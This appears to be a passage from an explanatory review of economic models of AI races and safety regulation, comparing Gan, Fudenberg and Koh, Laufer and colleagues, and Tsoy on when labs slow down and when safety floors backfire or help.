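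Part of the safety gain disappears because labs respond to lower risk by racing harder. In that example, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none to serve customers. No real company would do this. The labs do it in the model because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their goals, so the model probably exaggerates how far they would go. A company that feels safer could still plausibly move faster.

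### How much Gan assumed

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed a cap on each company's risk, rather than estimating them from evidence. The same example assumes that a safety regime would lower the risk to 40%, and Gan used that figure to set how quickly safety research works. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chose the value of k that would make them do so. The 8.3% is therefore what competition would have to be worth to explain a race of that speed, not a measurement of how much labs want to win.

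The gap shrinks if the danger is smaller. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% instead of 8.3%, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of k produces the assumed race, because impatience and the undercounting of shared danger alone would make labs go faster. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so the comparison isn't exact, but many researchers may think the danger is lower than the model requires.

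Other changes matter less. If the race at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. Fitting k is also impossible for races shorter than about 13 months, but if Gan keeps the original k, the labs race at full speed.

The benefit of delay depends most on safety research making progress while capabilities stand still or move slowly. Without that progress, a slower race would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, so the labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the race does, perhaps because the finished AI can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, the 6% omits the risk that remains after the race, even if the labs finish five times more carefully.

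### When firms slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means staying level with safety.

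Suppose a firm at full speed makes one step of progress a month, while safety improves by half a step. Each step raises the firm's profits by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%. If both firms slow to the rate at which safety improves, each gives up 1% a month by making half a step less progress, but avoids a 0.5% loss because its rival does the same. Each firm's monthly profit growth is therefore 0.5 percentage points lower. If the leading firm slows down alone, it gives up the full 1% a month until its rival catches up.

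If the risk of disaster from being ahead of safety is constant, these two costs divide the possible outcomes:

| Monthly risk when ahead of safety | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Racing |
| 0.5% to 1% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1% | Pacing |

Between 0.5% and 1%, firms do better by pacing, but only if each expects the other to pace too. This resembles the version of the two-firm game with two stable outcomes. A common rule could help just by moving both firms to the better outcome together, and neither would then want to leave it. Even without a rule, both might keep pacing because each knows that if it stopped, the other would race forever. Above 1%, a leader would rather slow down than keep racing, whatever its rival does.

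If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping capabilities level with safety.

Pacing is also harder if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that use new models internally for some time before releasing them, so a rival learns of a breakthrough only at release. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3% a month, their formula implies that pacing can hold with a delay of up to about five years if the monthly risk is 0.9%, about nine months if it is 0.6%, and about two months if it is 0.52%. An evaluator inside each company, as Amodei proposed, could shorten the delay if its findings reached the rival.

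The firms in this model care only about their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is below 0.5% a month, even though a risk of 0.5% a month adds up to nearly 6% a year. The public could reasonably want a common rule even where both firms would oppose one.

### A weak rule can make AI less safe

The firms discussed so far are rivals, but often one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both affect how safe the product is. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied rules that set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies.

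In the simplest version, the creator of the general model first raises its safety from 0, and the specialist can then raise it further. The two share the revenue, which increases with the safety of the final product. Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety, each firm gets half, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Raising safety from 0 to 0.25 would then cost 0.0625.

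| Rule | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.45 on specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2250 | 0.0225 |
| Floor of 0.60 on specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.2973 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.28 on creator and 0.56 on specialist | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.2016 | 0.2016 |

With no rule, each firm adds 0.25. Adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

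Without a rule, the product's safety is above 0.45. Requiring the specialist to meet a floor of 0.45 lowers safety to that level, because the creator can then save money by adding none itself. The specialist must raise safety from 0 to 0.45 alone. This costs it 0.2025, and its share of the revenue is 0.225, so it still makes a small profit and goes ahead. The creator also collects 0.225, without paying for any safety.

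Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the creator prefers to keep adding its 0.25, because a product that only meets the floor would earn it too little. Above 0.5, the rule raises safety, but the specialist pays for nearly all of it and makes no profit. In practice, the specialist would bargain for a bigger share. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floor backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

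Floors on both firms work better. The creator has to add 0.28, so it can't leave all the work to the specialist, and the specialist has to reach 0.56. Safety rises and both firms earn more than before.

The creator and the specialist couldn't get the same result by promising each other to add 0.28. Once the creator had done its part, the specialist could raise its profit from 0.2016 to 0.2025 by adding only 0.25. The creator would then earn 0.1866, less than without the deal. Laufer and colleagues call the rule a "commitment device" because it makes each firm's promise believable. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

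The example depends on customers paying more for a safer product and on the creator being able to predict exactly what the specialist will do. Laufer and colleagues found the same effect in numerical examples where firms also choose how well the product performs. In one example with a creator and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

### When competition makes firms more careful

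In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (October 2026) reached a more optimistic result about firms that use somebody else's model. Several such firms, for example travel agencies with AI chatbots, compete to sell similar products. An agency loses money when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and it can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

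A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can also win customers from its rivals. Winning those customers benefits the agency but not the agencies as a group, because its rivals lose them. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. If there are five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), then by Tsoy's formula a saving in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to one firm as it would be if all five acted together. If doubling the safety data also halves the cost of accidents, the firms end up with about 50% more safety data than the group would choose.

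However, adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Each new competitor also cuts the others' sales, and a firm with smaller sales gains less from reducing its accidents. The company that supplies the underlying model may also spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and can't collect the full value of its safety work from the firms that benefit.

Tsoy found no case in which a minimum safety level backfired. A minimum for the firms leaves the supplier's safety work the same or increases it. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their model's simpler treatment of safety costs and its lack of competing specialists. Rules in Tsoy's model can still be so strict that firms give up using AI or the supplier leaves the market. Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

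### Why the models disagree

| Model | What helps a firm win business | Who loses in a disaster or accident | Effect of binding everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as extended by Bova and colleagues | Speed | Every team | A shared prize makes the race safer |
| Han and colleagues | Speed | The unsafe developer | Helps at moderate risk, harms at low risk |
| Gan | Finishing early | Every lab | Cuts risk far more than one lab can |
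| Fudenberg and Koh | Capability | Both firms | Could help most at moderate risk |
| Laufer and colleagues | Safety | Not modelled | Well-chosen floors on both firms raise safety |
| Tsoy | Low costs, including accidents | The firm using the model | Raises safety, but can cut profits |

The results in Gan and Tsoy both come from firms trying to take business from rivals. Competition makes firms less careful in Gan's model, where they win business by being early, and more careful in Tsoy's, where they win it by having fewer accidents. Which model fits depends on the kind of harm. Customers and firms quickly notice a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can't compare developers by how many catastrophes they have caused. An AI developer probably faces both pressures at once, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

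The models also include different losses. Han and colleagues can recommend leaving unsafe developers alone because, in their model, only those developers bear the damage. In Gan's model, all the labs lose if one causes a catastrophe, but Gan leaves out everyone else's losses. Adding the public's losses would strengthen the case for a common rule in both models, and in Han and colleagues' model it would shrink the range of risks at which a rule does harm.

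Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether firms need a law to slow down. Gan argues that labs would break a voluntary pledge on speed because each would gain by speeding up again. That follows from a model in which no lab can respond when another breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so they may hold each other to the slower pace if the danger is high enough and neither can hide its progress for long. Real developers fall between the two models because they see each other's releases within hours but know little about what their rivals use internally.

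In all six models, a firm can improve safety by spending time, money or computing power. The models differ on whether safety also improves without the firm's help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it improves at the same rate however fast the firms go. Gan's equations allow safety research to become more productive as AI models improve, but Gan's figures are calculated without this effect. If researchers need the newest AI models to learn how to control them, slowing capabilities would slow safety too, and a long delay would achieve less than Gan's figure of 69 months implies.
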